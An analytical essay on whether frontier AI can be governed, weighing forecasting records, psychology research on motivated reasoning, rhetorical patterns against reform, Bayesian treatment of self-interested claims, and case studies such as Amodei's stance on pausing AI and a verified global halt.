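Many arguments that AI is ungovernable depend on a forecast of the technology, such as how soon a single chip will be able to train a dangerous model. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, show that long-range technology forecasts have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72%, though he did not present this as a strictly scientific prediction. Use in the United States has reached about 92%.

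Modis has argued for years with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology as a whole to keep growing exponentially. Modis thinks growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Early data can hardly settle which of them is right. Suppose both curves start at 1% of the S-curve's ceiling. When the exponential has doubled three times, it is at 8% of the ceiling and the S-curve is at 7.5%. After ten doublings, the exponential is at about ten times the ceiling and the S-curve is at 91% of it.

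Fisher and Severini conclude that such disputes rest on beliefs about history as much as on technical knowledge, and that researchers have no agreed method for resolving them. AI's rapid progress since they wrote supports those who expected fast growth, but it can't show how long the growth will last.

A modest change in a trend can shift a policy deadline by years. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, then in about five years one H100 chip could train a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the rate drops to threefold after two years, that would take almost seven years.

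Predictions can also affect whether they come true. Kennedy's warning may have helped prevent the world he described. Fisher and Severini fear the opposite effect with AI. They think a widespread belief that human-level AI is inevitable could become the main reason it happens.

### How AI compares

There are few reliable counts, so it is more useful to ask which past cases AI resembles. The table compares frontier AI with five past cases on features that seem to have made control easier or harder.

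| Case | Visible harm | Substitutes | Actors to control | Detectability | Cost of abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Obvious after 1945 | Protection by an ally | A few dozen governments | Fairly high | High for states with armed rivals | Nine nuclear powers |
| CFCs | Ozone hole from 1985 | Available within a few years | A few dozen producers | High | Low once substitutes existed | Almost complete phase-out |
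| Vinyl chloride | Deaths of workers | Cleaner ways to make PVC | A few dozen plants | High | Moderate | Compliance within 18 months |
| Alcohol | Familiar and widely tolerated | Few that drinkers wanted | Millions of people | Low | High for drinkers | Less drinking, then repeal |
| Music file sharing | Lost sales, which users did not see | Cheap streaming, but only later | Tens of millions of people | Moderate, but too many cases to pursue | Low, but users had to pay for music | Copying continued until streaming replaced much of it |
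| Frontier AI | Some incidents, with the worst harms still hypothetical | Less capable models | A few leading developers and many followers | High for large training runs, low for copied models | High if rivals continue | Undecided |

No single feature decides the result. Some states had a great deal to lose by giving up nuclear weapons, yet the weapons spread slowly, probably because few governments could build them and other states could detect their attempts. File sharers had little to lose by stopping, but there were too many of them to control. In these five cases, the number of actors mattered more than how much each wanted the technology, though that is too few to prove a pattern.

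For rules about training frontier models, the closest precedents in the table are nuclear weapons and CFCs, since only a few organisations can do the work and large sites are hard to hide. Control over nuclear weapons has been partial and has needed constant effort. The CFC phase-out went much further because giving them up became cheap. For rules about models that anyone can download, the better comparison is file sharing, where the record of attempts at control is discouraging.

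How much anyone gives up by abstaining also depends on what a rule requires. A halt to training is closer to nuclear disarmament, but a rule that makes developers test their models and report incidents lets them keep selling those models, much as the chemical companies kept making PVC.

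## How do interests and wishes distort judgements of what is possible?

The chemical companies that called the vinyl chloride limit infeasible would have had to pay to meet it. Many people who now say that AI cannot be governed also stand to lose from governance. Motivated pessimism is the belief, real or professed, that governance must fail, held because it suits the holder rather than because the evidence supports it. Some motivated pessimists are lying, but others have persuaded themselves. People who want governance to work can be just as biased toward believing that it will.

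### Believing what one can justify

Psychologists call this kind of self-persuasion motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the research and concluded that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough reasons to convince a neutral observer. Their search for reasons feels objective because they don't notice that they are recalling only the evidence that helps.

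In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article about the dangers of caffeine for women. Most found it somewhat convincing, but women who drank a lot of caffeine were sceptical, according to The Southern Star's *What happens when facts feel threatening*. Kunda also told her mother, a heavy smoker, about an article on the harm of smoking during pregnancy. Her mother dismissed it by pointing to her tall sons.

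People can find support for almost any view of AI governance in the history of regulation, such as Prohibition and Napster if they hope it will fail, or the protection of the ozone layer if they hope it will succeed.

In *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. People rated otherwise identical information more favourably when it supported their politics. The average correlation was 0.245, so politics accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings. Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased.

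Biased judgements can also have causes other than wishes. Someone who has watched ten technology laws fail has reason to distrust a study that predicts the eleventh will succeed, even if she hopes it will. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) say in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that researchers still have trouble telling motivated reasoning from other causes of bias.

A preregistered experiment before the 2016 US presidential election tried to separate the effect of people's wishes from the effect of their expectations. The 900 participants said whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win, and then saw new evidence. They changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it matched what they had expected. Wishes can therefore affect judgements of what is likely, at least in politics.

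### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this by telling Americans that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then describing a policy response. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, and 55% did when it relied on the free market. The policy did not affect whether Democrats accepted the forecast. In another experiment, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

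These experiments were small. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports samples of 120 to 188 people and says larger ones would give a clearer picture. If 40 Republicans read each version of the climate policy, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 53 percentage points.

A much larger experiment tested a different motive and found no effect. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) recruited 4,000 US adults and let some of them keep $20 that would otherwise have gone to a climate charity. About 41% took the money. The researchers expected people given this chance to excuse themselves by doubting climate science. They then asked participants how many of 100 climate scientists doubted that humans were the main cause of global warming. People who could have taken the money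 guessed 33 on average, and those who never had the chance guessed 36. This small difference was the opposite of what the researchers expected and could easily have been due to chance.

An AI executive has far more than $20 at stake, and participants in this experiment earned more for accurate guesses. But the result still gives us reason not to assume that anyone who profits from a belief holds it for that reason. Another reason for caution is that when researchers recently repeated studies from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, including psychology, only about half of the papers' findings held up.

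Solution aversion would lead people who dislike regulation to doubt that AI is dangerous. Campbell and Kay did not test whether it also makes people think regulation would fail.

### Coming to like what seems inevitable

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, studied the reverse effect, of expectations on wishes. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each survey included an invented expert forecast, and the forecasts ranged from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when they read that he would probably win, and Democrats rated it as less desirable when they read that he would probably lose. The forecasts did not significantly change the ratings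 of people who supported neither party.

In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that their tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing. They disliked a very large increase less when it was more likely, and liked a very large cut less when it was less likely. Likelihood had no such effect on their views of small changes, which suggests that people rationalise only what matters to them.

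The psychologist Kristin Laurin later looked for the same tendency outside the laboratory. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she reported that people came to accept new policies more once they took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably just after it began than just before. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers there remembered having smoked less in those places than they had previously reported. Americans rated Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his inauguration. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, even people who had preferred another candidate did so.

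These findings support each other, but a large experiment failed to support one theory behind them. Kay and his co-authors drew partly on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to reduce uncomfortable conflicts between them. *When Replication Fails* (2024) discusses an attempt by 39 laboratories to repeat a classic dissonance experiment with 4,898 people. The theory predicted that participants who freely chose to argue against their own views would change their minds more than those who had little choice, but they did not.

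If the effect is real, people who hear that uncontrolled AI is inevitable may come to view it more favorably and resist it less. The same tendency would help a regulator once a law was in force. Laurin says polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate the opposition it eventually meets.

### Three ways to oppose a reform

The economist Albert Hirschman collected two centuries of arguments against social and political reforms in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found three recurring forms:

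- Futility: the reform will change nothing.
- Perversity: the reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve.
- Jeopardy: the reform will endanger something valuable that people already have.

All three are common in debates about AI. Critics of a rule say that developers will evade it, that it will leave the technology to less careful developers, or that it will make the United States lose its lead over China.

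Hirschman noticed that the arguments from futility and perversity are hard to reconcile, because a reform that changes nothing can't also make things worse. The claim that a reform "will do nothing" is just as hard to reconcile with the claim that it "will wreck the industry".

A critic can consistently claim that a rule would harm the industry and still leave the danger in place. Careful companies might comply at great expense while reckless ones moved abroad. Or the critic might say that the rule would be useless if nobody enforced it and ruinous if somebody did. Both arguments can be checked. The first depends on how many dangerous developers could really leave, and the second ignores the possibility of moderate enforcement.

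*Discourses of Climate Delay* (William Lamb and colleagues, 2020) similarly catalogues the arguments of people who accept that the climate is changing but resist strong action. Some of these arguments shift responsibility to others, recommend only painless measures, or dwell on the downsides of acting. Others recommend giving up, on the grounds that serious change is impossible in a democracy or that it is already too late.

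Saying "China will not stop" shifts responsibility in much the same way, and saying "the models are already out there" can be a form of surrender. A company could call regulation premature while its technology is new and hopeless once everyone is using it, without ever supporting a rule. But Lamb and his co-authors acknowledge that arguments for delay often build on legitimate concerns. For example, it is too late to recall an open-weight model that people around the world have downloaded.

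### "Inevitable, unless..."

Opponents of regulation are not the only people who claim that the future is fixed. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts from three camps. The texts came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Marc Andreessen, who helps to fund the Leading the Future super PACs; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which opposes harmful AI systems and wants research to serve marginalised communities.

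Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy their authors favour. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments build an international "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen expects prosperity unless regulators and other critics obstruct it, and DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities gain power over it. The researchers worry that such stories make other policies seem pointless. They also cite earlier work that found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany describe AI as inevitable.

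Three manifestos are a small sample, and manifestos tend to exaggerate. The researchers also give too little weight to the word "unless". A doctor who says that a patient will die without surgery is not a fatalist, and Kennedy's forecast of up to 25 nuclear powers was conditional in the same way. Only the much stronger claim that AI will be developed whatever anyone does would make governance pointless.

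### Who gains from optimism?

People who work on AI governance have their own reasons to believe in it. Researchers who design ways to verify treaties need funders to think that verification could work. Auditors gain customers when a law requires audits. Officials gain staff and influence from a law they enforce, and legislators who spent years negotiating it will be reluctant to call it a failure. Advocacy groups probably raise the most money when a problem seems urgent but solvable, so claims that there is still time to act, but not much, deserve caution.

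Hirschman found that reformers have stock arguments too. They claim that a new reform will strengthen earlier ones, that disaster will follow if nobody acts, or that history is on their side. The first claim can hide conflicts between reforms. For example, supporters of AI regulation may want both strict limits on who can hold model weights and wide access for independent researchers.

Companies that ask for regulation may also gain from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Dario Amodei is sincere about slowing AI development, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. They would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. At the time, Anthropic was also ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

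Karpf may be right about the benefit, but a rule that costs Anthropic less than its rivals could still make all of them safer. He also says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, although Amodei has proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models.

Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is stronger because it doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. If evaluators sit beside Anthropic's employees, have the same skills and earn a fifth as much, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Bank supervisors also work inside the companies they watch, but the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose large fines.

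### Despair and the wish to be excused

People can find pessimism convenient even without a financial interest. Hutmacher and colleagues note that a wish to save effort may be enough to bias reasoning, though some psychologists think such wishes matter only when they affect how people see themselves. If AI cannot be governed, voters don't have to read dull bills about it and legislators don't have to fight for them. An engineer who feels uneasy about working at an AI company can tell herself that somebody else would do the job anyway.

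Despair can also protect people from disappointment. The students who thought a large tuition cut unlikely also found it less attractive. Similarly, campaigners who expect to lose a vote on an AI law may decide that the law was not worth having. Misjudging the law's value in this way could lead them to give up just as surely as misjudging its chances.

Some people despair of governing AI because they have looked at the evidence, and they wish it were different. They don't hold this view because it comforts them, so anyone who disagrees has to answer their reasons.

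### How much should a speaker's interest count?

Bayes' rule shows how much to learn from someone who might say the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose the probability that a policy is infeasible is 0.3 before anyone speaks. If I stands for "the policy is infeasible" and S for "the speaker says it is", then

P(I | S) = P(S | I) × 0.3 / [P(S | I) × 0.3 + P(S | not I) × 0.7].

Suppose the probability that a policy is infeasible is initially 0.3. A lobbyist who would call it infeasible with probability 0.9 if it were, and 0.8 if it were not, raises that probability only to 0.33 by saying so. An engineer with no stake might call it infeasible with probability 0.7 if it were, and 0.2 if it were not, so her statement would raise the probability to 0.6. The table also shows the results if each of them says the policy is feasible.

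| Speaker | Calls it infeasible if it is | Calls it infeasible if it is not | Probability of infeasibility after "infeasible" | After "feasible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Engineer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

A lobbyist's statement is much more informative when it goes against the lobbyist's interest. An AI company that admits it could comply with an expensive rule therefore deserves more attention than one that says it couldn't.

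The same calculation applies to optimists. Suppose an institute that depends on governance grants would call the policy feasible with probability 0.9 if it were feasible and 0.8 if it were not. Its endorsement then raises the probability that the policy is feasible only from 0.70 to 0.72.

Ten lobbyists who had each investigated the policy independently would together raise the probability of infeasibility to 0.58, almost as much as one disinterested engineer would. If all ten were repeating the same briefing, the probability would stay at 0.33.

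These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate, but a company's record can help. If the company has called every proposed rule unworkable, including several it later followed without difficulty, its next warning is weak evidence that a rule is unworkable.

### When motive is beside the point

Bayes' rule applied in this way measures the value of testimony, where listeners have to take someone's word. But when other people can check an argument's premises, rejecting the argument because of who made it or why is known as the genetic fallacy.

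Suppose a developer of open-weight models says that no government can delete every copy of a model people have downloaded. The developer benefits if governments believe this. But the developer's reason, that nobody knows where all the copies are, would be just as good if a regulator gave it.

If a developer says that its engineers studied a proposed safety test and found it impossible to perform, outsiders have only its word, so its interest affects how far they should trust the claim. If the developer publishes the study, outsiders can judge the evidence directly. They should still look for evidence the developer left out, since an interested party can choose which true things to mention. But they would have to find a fault in the study before rejecting it.

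## How can a sound argument be told from a convenient one?

Anyone looking for a fault in an argument that governance must fail can ask eight questions about it:

1. Does the speaker name an actor, a goal, a degree of success and a date?
2. Is the obstacle one of logic, physics, cost, institutions or will?
3. Would the same reasoning have ruled out regimes that worked?
4. Does the argument count against one policy instrument or all of them?
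5. Is partial success worth anything, or is one failure fatal?
6. What evidence would change the speaker's mind, and has any done so?
7. Would the obstacle remain if people stopped believing in it?
8. Does the speaker act as if the claim were true?

Such arguments deserve this scrutiny because a claim of infeasibility can end a debate. Southwood and Goodin explain in *Infeasibility as a normative argument-stopper* that if a government cannot do something, it makes no sense to say it should, however good the result would be. They add that people who disagree about values can, in principle, still agree that a thing cannot be done. The claim is therefore tempting to anyone stuck in an argument about values. Justice Everywhere's *Migration & Feasibility* argues that politicians who call admitting more refugees infeasible hardly ever base this on a feasibility study.

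### What exactly is impossible?

An argument that names no actor or date is hard to refute, because its defender can switch to another version. "Britain alone cannot stop a company in California from training a frontier model next year" is specific enough to test, since anyone can check what powers Britain has. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) is too vague when it says that a pause "just does not work", but it supports this with the more precise argument that governments could not enforce a pause agreement against a large and powerful state even if they detected a violation. Because a vague slogan can have good reasoning behind it, critics should test the most plausible version of a claim instead of the one that is easiest to refute.

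The kind of obstacle determines what could remove it. No amount of money can make a risk-scoring tool satisfy every measure of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates, because the obstacle is mathematical. Critics who call open borders infeasible, by contrast, often mean that the consequences would be unacceptable. Southwood and Goodin reply that this is a judgement about values. People who think open borders are important enough will accept the consequences, so calling the policy infeasible doesn't settle the disagreement. People who benefit from closed borders may also overestimate how bad the consequences of opening them would be.

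Not every lack of will is an excuse, though. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that many ordinary judgements of feasibility take account of whatever stops people from trying. Southwood and Goodin allow for some of these cases. Their example is a pianist with such a horror of "Chopsticks" that no reward or threat could make her play it.

### Does the argument prove too much?

An argument must contain a mistake if it would also have ruled out a regime that worked. The claim that governments that distrust each other will never admit inspectors to their secret sites fails this test because, as Barnett points out, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties. The argument that nobody can recall a widely copied file is consistent with precedent, since encryption software and pirated music stayed in circulation. But a precedent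 can mislead if its success depended on something AI lacks. Inspectors can count missiles, for example, so START does not show that they could find a small group of AI researchers working in secret.

Many arguments that AI cannot be governed defeat only one policy instrument, so one test is whether the alternatives would fail for the same reason. A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient, but duties that apply to large developers whatever compute they use avoid this problem. The argument against recalling model weights is more general, because a court order and a treaty would both fail unless somebody knew where all the copies were. Supporters of governance can misuse this test by listing many alternatives that share a weakness. For example, a cap on training and a ban on running dangerous models both depend on knowing where the chips are.

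Whether a partly effective rule is worth having depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, and a rule stops nine of them. If the models help people commit fraud, the rule may prevent a good deal of it. If they could help someone start a pandemic, the tenth model may be enough, and a critic can fairly say that one gap defeats the rule. That objection would be wrong for labels on AI-generated images, which are useful even if some forgers remove them. A partly effective rule can also be worse than none, because careless developers may take the lead if only careful ones obey it.

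### Evidence, belief and action

People whose views rest on evidence should be able to say what would change their minds. Amodei, for example, changed his mind about slowing AI development. He wrote in September 2026 that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He said that current models were far more informative, and that the speed of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that developers needed more time.

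If a commentator said in 2025 that China would never discuss AI safety with the United States, then called the talks meaningless once they began, it would seem that no evidence could satisfy him, though the talks might really be meaningless. A change of mind doesn't prove that someone is following the evidence either. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower pace.

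Some obstacles to governing AI consist largely of people's expectations. Leahy and Gabe discussed pauses with investors, politicians and people who work on AI safety. They report that too many of them said it would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence stopped, but that this was infeasible, so they would argue for something milder. If all these people keep quiet, legislators will see little support for stopping, which makes it less feasible. The copies of a released model, by contrast, would stay on people's drives whatever anyone believed. Asking whether an obstacle depends on expectations can make it look easier to remove than it is, because a developer who stops believing in the race will still fall behind if everyone else keeps racing.

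Speakers' actions can show whether they believe what they say. Suppose a developer says that nobody can recall released weights. If it therefore tests each model thoroughly before publishing it, it is acting on the claim. If it instead promises to withdraw any model that proves dangerous, it is contradicting the claim, though that does not make the claim false.

### Multiplying the hurdles

Sceptics often list everything that would have to go right. Suppose an AI treaty will work only if the United States seeks one, China negotiates, both admit inspectors, the inspections work, and both governments punish violations. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of all five seems to be

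0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

This is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious AI accident. If it happens, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if it does not, each has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%.

But an accident would not improve the inspectors' equipment. If inspections have a 50% chance of working with or without an accident, the total is about 16%, still five times the first estimate. Barnett gives a reason to expect such links. Leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be worried enough to enforce an agreement.

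Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six hurdles and given Trump a 50% chance of clearing each. After Trump cleared the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

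Yudkowsky blames three errors for forecasts that make an outcome look unlikely by breaking it into steps. People don't fully imagine how different the world would be if the earlier steps had succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to give each step a middling probability, so a motivated sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps.

One surprising nomination does not prove the method wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. He was right that such conditional probabilities can be multiplied, but they are hard to estimate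 well.

### Answering obstacles one at a time

Optimists can make the reverse error by considering each obstacle separately and ignoring how the obstacles combine. If governments have an 80% chance of overcoming each of five independent obstacles, their chance of overcoming all five is only 33%.

A solution to one problem can also worsen another. If developers learn to train dangerous models across many small groups of chips, governments can respond by monitoring smaller groups. That would make inspections more intrusive, which would give governments another reason to refuse them. Barnett lists many such links between problems. For example, better training methods are more dangerous if governments have lost track of many chips, because people can use the methods on those chips.

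*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a related way to exaggerate the chance of an outcome. Suppose a treaty could come about in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 2% chance, for a total of 20%. An optimist who estimates each at 6% will get a total of 60%, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

### Four pessimistic claims

The table applies the eight questions to three common claims and to a statement that Amodei made in November 2026.

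| Question | Nobody can define AI for legal purposes | Nobody can recall released weights | No pause is possible without losing to China | Amodei: stopping or pausing is "infeasible and undesirable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the details clear? | No. It depends on the law's purpose | Yes, if it means every copy of a popular model | Partly. It leaves out who pauses, for how long and what "losing" means | No. It does not say who would stop, or for how long |
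| What is the obstacle? | Drafting, which is a task for institutions | Physical copies in unknown places | China's will, and the difficulty of verification | Other people's will, mixed with a judgement about values |
| Would it have ruled out regimes that worked? | Yes. Securities law relies on vaguer terms | No. Copied music stayed in circulation too | Yes, if it covers mutual limits, which rivals have placed on missiles | Yes, if it covers every pause, since biologists paused some research in 1974 |
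| One instrument or all? | One. Laws can refer to uses, compute or companies | All ways of recalling a model, but not ways of preventing the next release | Mainly a long pause by one country | Stops and pauses, but not slower development |
| Does partial success count? | Yes. A few misclassified models do little harm | For fraud, yes. For pandemics, perhaps not | Yes. A short pause uses up only part of a lead | Yes. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk |
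| What evidence would matter? | Laws that work, and some are already in force | A way to find every copy, which nobody has | A Chinese offer to accept inspections. So far there have only been talks | Evidence that nobody can build AI safely, though he does not say what would count |
| Would it remain if people stopped believing it? | No, for most laws. Drafters could get on with the work | Yes | Partly. Each side's distrust feeds the other's | Partly. A joint pause is easier if each side expects the other to join |
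| Do speakers act on it? | Not always. Some critics propose rules about uses, which also need definitions | Developers who keep dangerous models private do | Not consistently. Washington has both loosened and tightened chip controls | Mostly. Anthropic is slowing some work without stopping |

The claim about definitions is a good objection to a law that covers everything called AI or bans superintelligence by name, but a poor one to AI laws in general. As Anthropic points out in its policy framework, several American states already require companies to publish their safety practices. California wrote its law without first settling what intelligence is.

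The claim about released weights does best, though people misuse it when they infer that controls on the next release are pointless too.

The claim about China combines several claims. If the United States alone paused for several years, it would probably lose its lead, which is only months long by some measures. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September shows that a short pause need not have that effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. A longer lead would allow a longer pause, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the lead, partly to allow more time for managing risks.

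None of this rules out a mutual pause. Fudan University in Shanghai pointed out that this is the kind of pause Anthropic discussed in June. A critic of that proposal would have to show that China would cheat or refuse to join.

### Amodei's "infeasible and undesirable"

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development. He wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely.

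None of these reasons shows that a stop is infeasible. The benefits of AI and the prospect of building it safely are reasons not to want a stop. The danger from authoritarian states is a reason not to stop alone, and it counts against a joint stop only if nobody can persuade China to join and keep its word. In the same sentence, Amodei says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", which implies that Anthropic can stop and is choosing not to.

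Amodei may have meant a worldwide stop. There is a serious case that this is infeasible today, much of which Anthropic set out in its June report. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, took that report as a call for an industry-wide pause. Quartz (2026) quotes a more limited statement, that it would be good for the world "to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing. A person can want the option to pause without wanting to use it, so the June report and the November essay are compatible. But if Anthropic is trying to help create that option, "infeasible" should mean "infeasible for now", and Amodei does not say what would have to change to make a stop feasible.

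Amodei's actions fit a belief in slowing AI development without stopping it. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison.

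Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is less dismissive. He works at the AI Futures Project, which has modelled the effect of such waiting periods. Its estimates are medians with wide uncertainty and assume that developers keep to the waiting period as AI does more of the research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
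|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei's choice of words matters for the reason Southwood and Goodin give. If a stop is infeasible, nobody has to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. If it is only undesirable, Amodei has to defend his view that good choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic's commercial interest in carrying on is a reason to examine that defence closely, but it does not show he is wrong.

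### A verified global halt

Optimists should have to answer the same questions. For example, the claim that a verified global halt to frontier AI development is achievable lacks an actor and a date. One specific version is that the United States and China could, by 2030, stop all training above a fixed amount of compute worldwide and keep it stopped for ten years.

Neither government has agreed to a halt, some of the monitoring technology still needs research, and nobody knows how to verify that a state is not secretly developing better training methods. Leaders might become more willing to try a halt if they believed it was possible, but that belief would not produce the missing technology. Lawford-Smith adds that a feasible outcome must be reasonably stable, so an agreement that collapsed after a year would not meet a ten-year goal.

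One test of an optimistic claim is whether the same reasoning would have predicted success for a regime that failed. Someone who relied on signatures alone, for example, would have trusted the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. Supporters of an AI halt can reply that inspectors would watch the large sites that training needs, but this does not answer the worry about secret research.

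A halt also depends heavily on a single tool, chip controls. If a few chips became enough to train a dangerous model, a rule about large sites would not cover it. A halt that works in most places could still delay dangerous models, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks a single superintelligent system could kill everyone.

The Internet Governance Project also objects that nobody could force a powerful government to comply, and that a halt would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. Supporters of a halt can't answer these objections separately, because stricter enforcement would probably require more surveillance.

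Nobody knows where Barnett's points of no return are, so it is also hard to say what would convince supporters that they are wrong. Supporters could make their claim easier to test by naming a result that would count against it, such as a trial in which inspectors repeatedly missed a large hidden training run.

Barnett and Lifland do act on their beliefs. Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips now. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, which suggests that he does not take an agreement for granted.

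The claim is therefore unproven. A weaker claim is easier to defend, which is that both governments could probably stop very large training runs at known sites within a few years if they seriously tried and admitted resident inspectors. This would not be a complete halt, because it would not cover hidden sites or research.

### Where careful people still disagree

Lifland and Amodei could agree on every fact about chips and inspections and still disagree about a halt, because they expect safety research to take different amounts of time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. The United States might gain that much time by combining its lead with tighter export controls, without waiting for China. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years. If he is right, the American lead is far too short, and an agreement with China is worth seeking even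 if it is unlikely to succeed.

People can also disagree about how much a single event would help with several steps at once. After the attack on Hugging Face, the United States and China set up an incident channel and American companies signed a voluntary accord, but neither government accepted limits on training. A pessimist can take this as evidence that shocks achieve little, while an optimist can reply that nobody died and that a worse accident would have a larger effect. One incident cannot settle this disagreement, which heavily affects the estimate for the five-step treaty.
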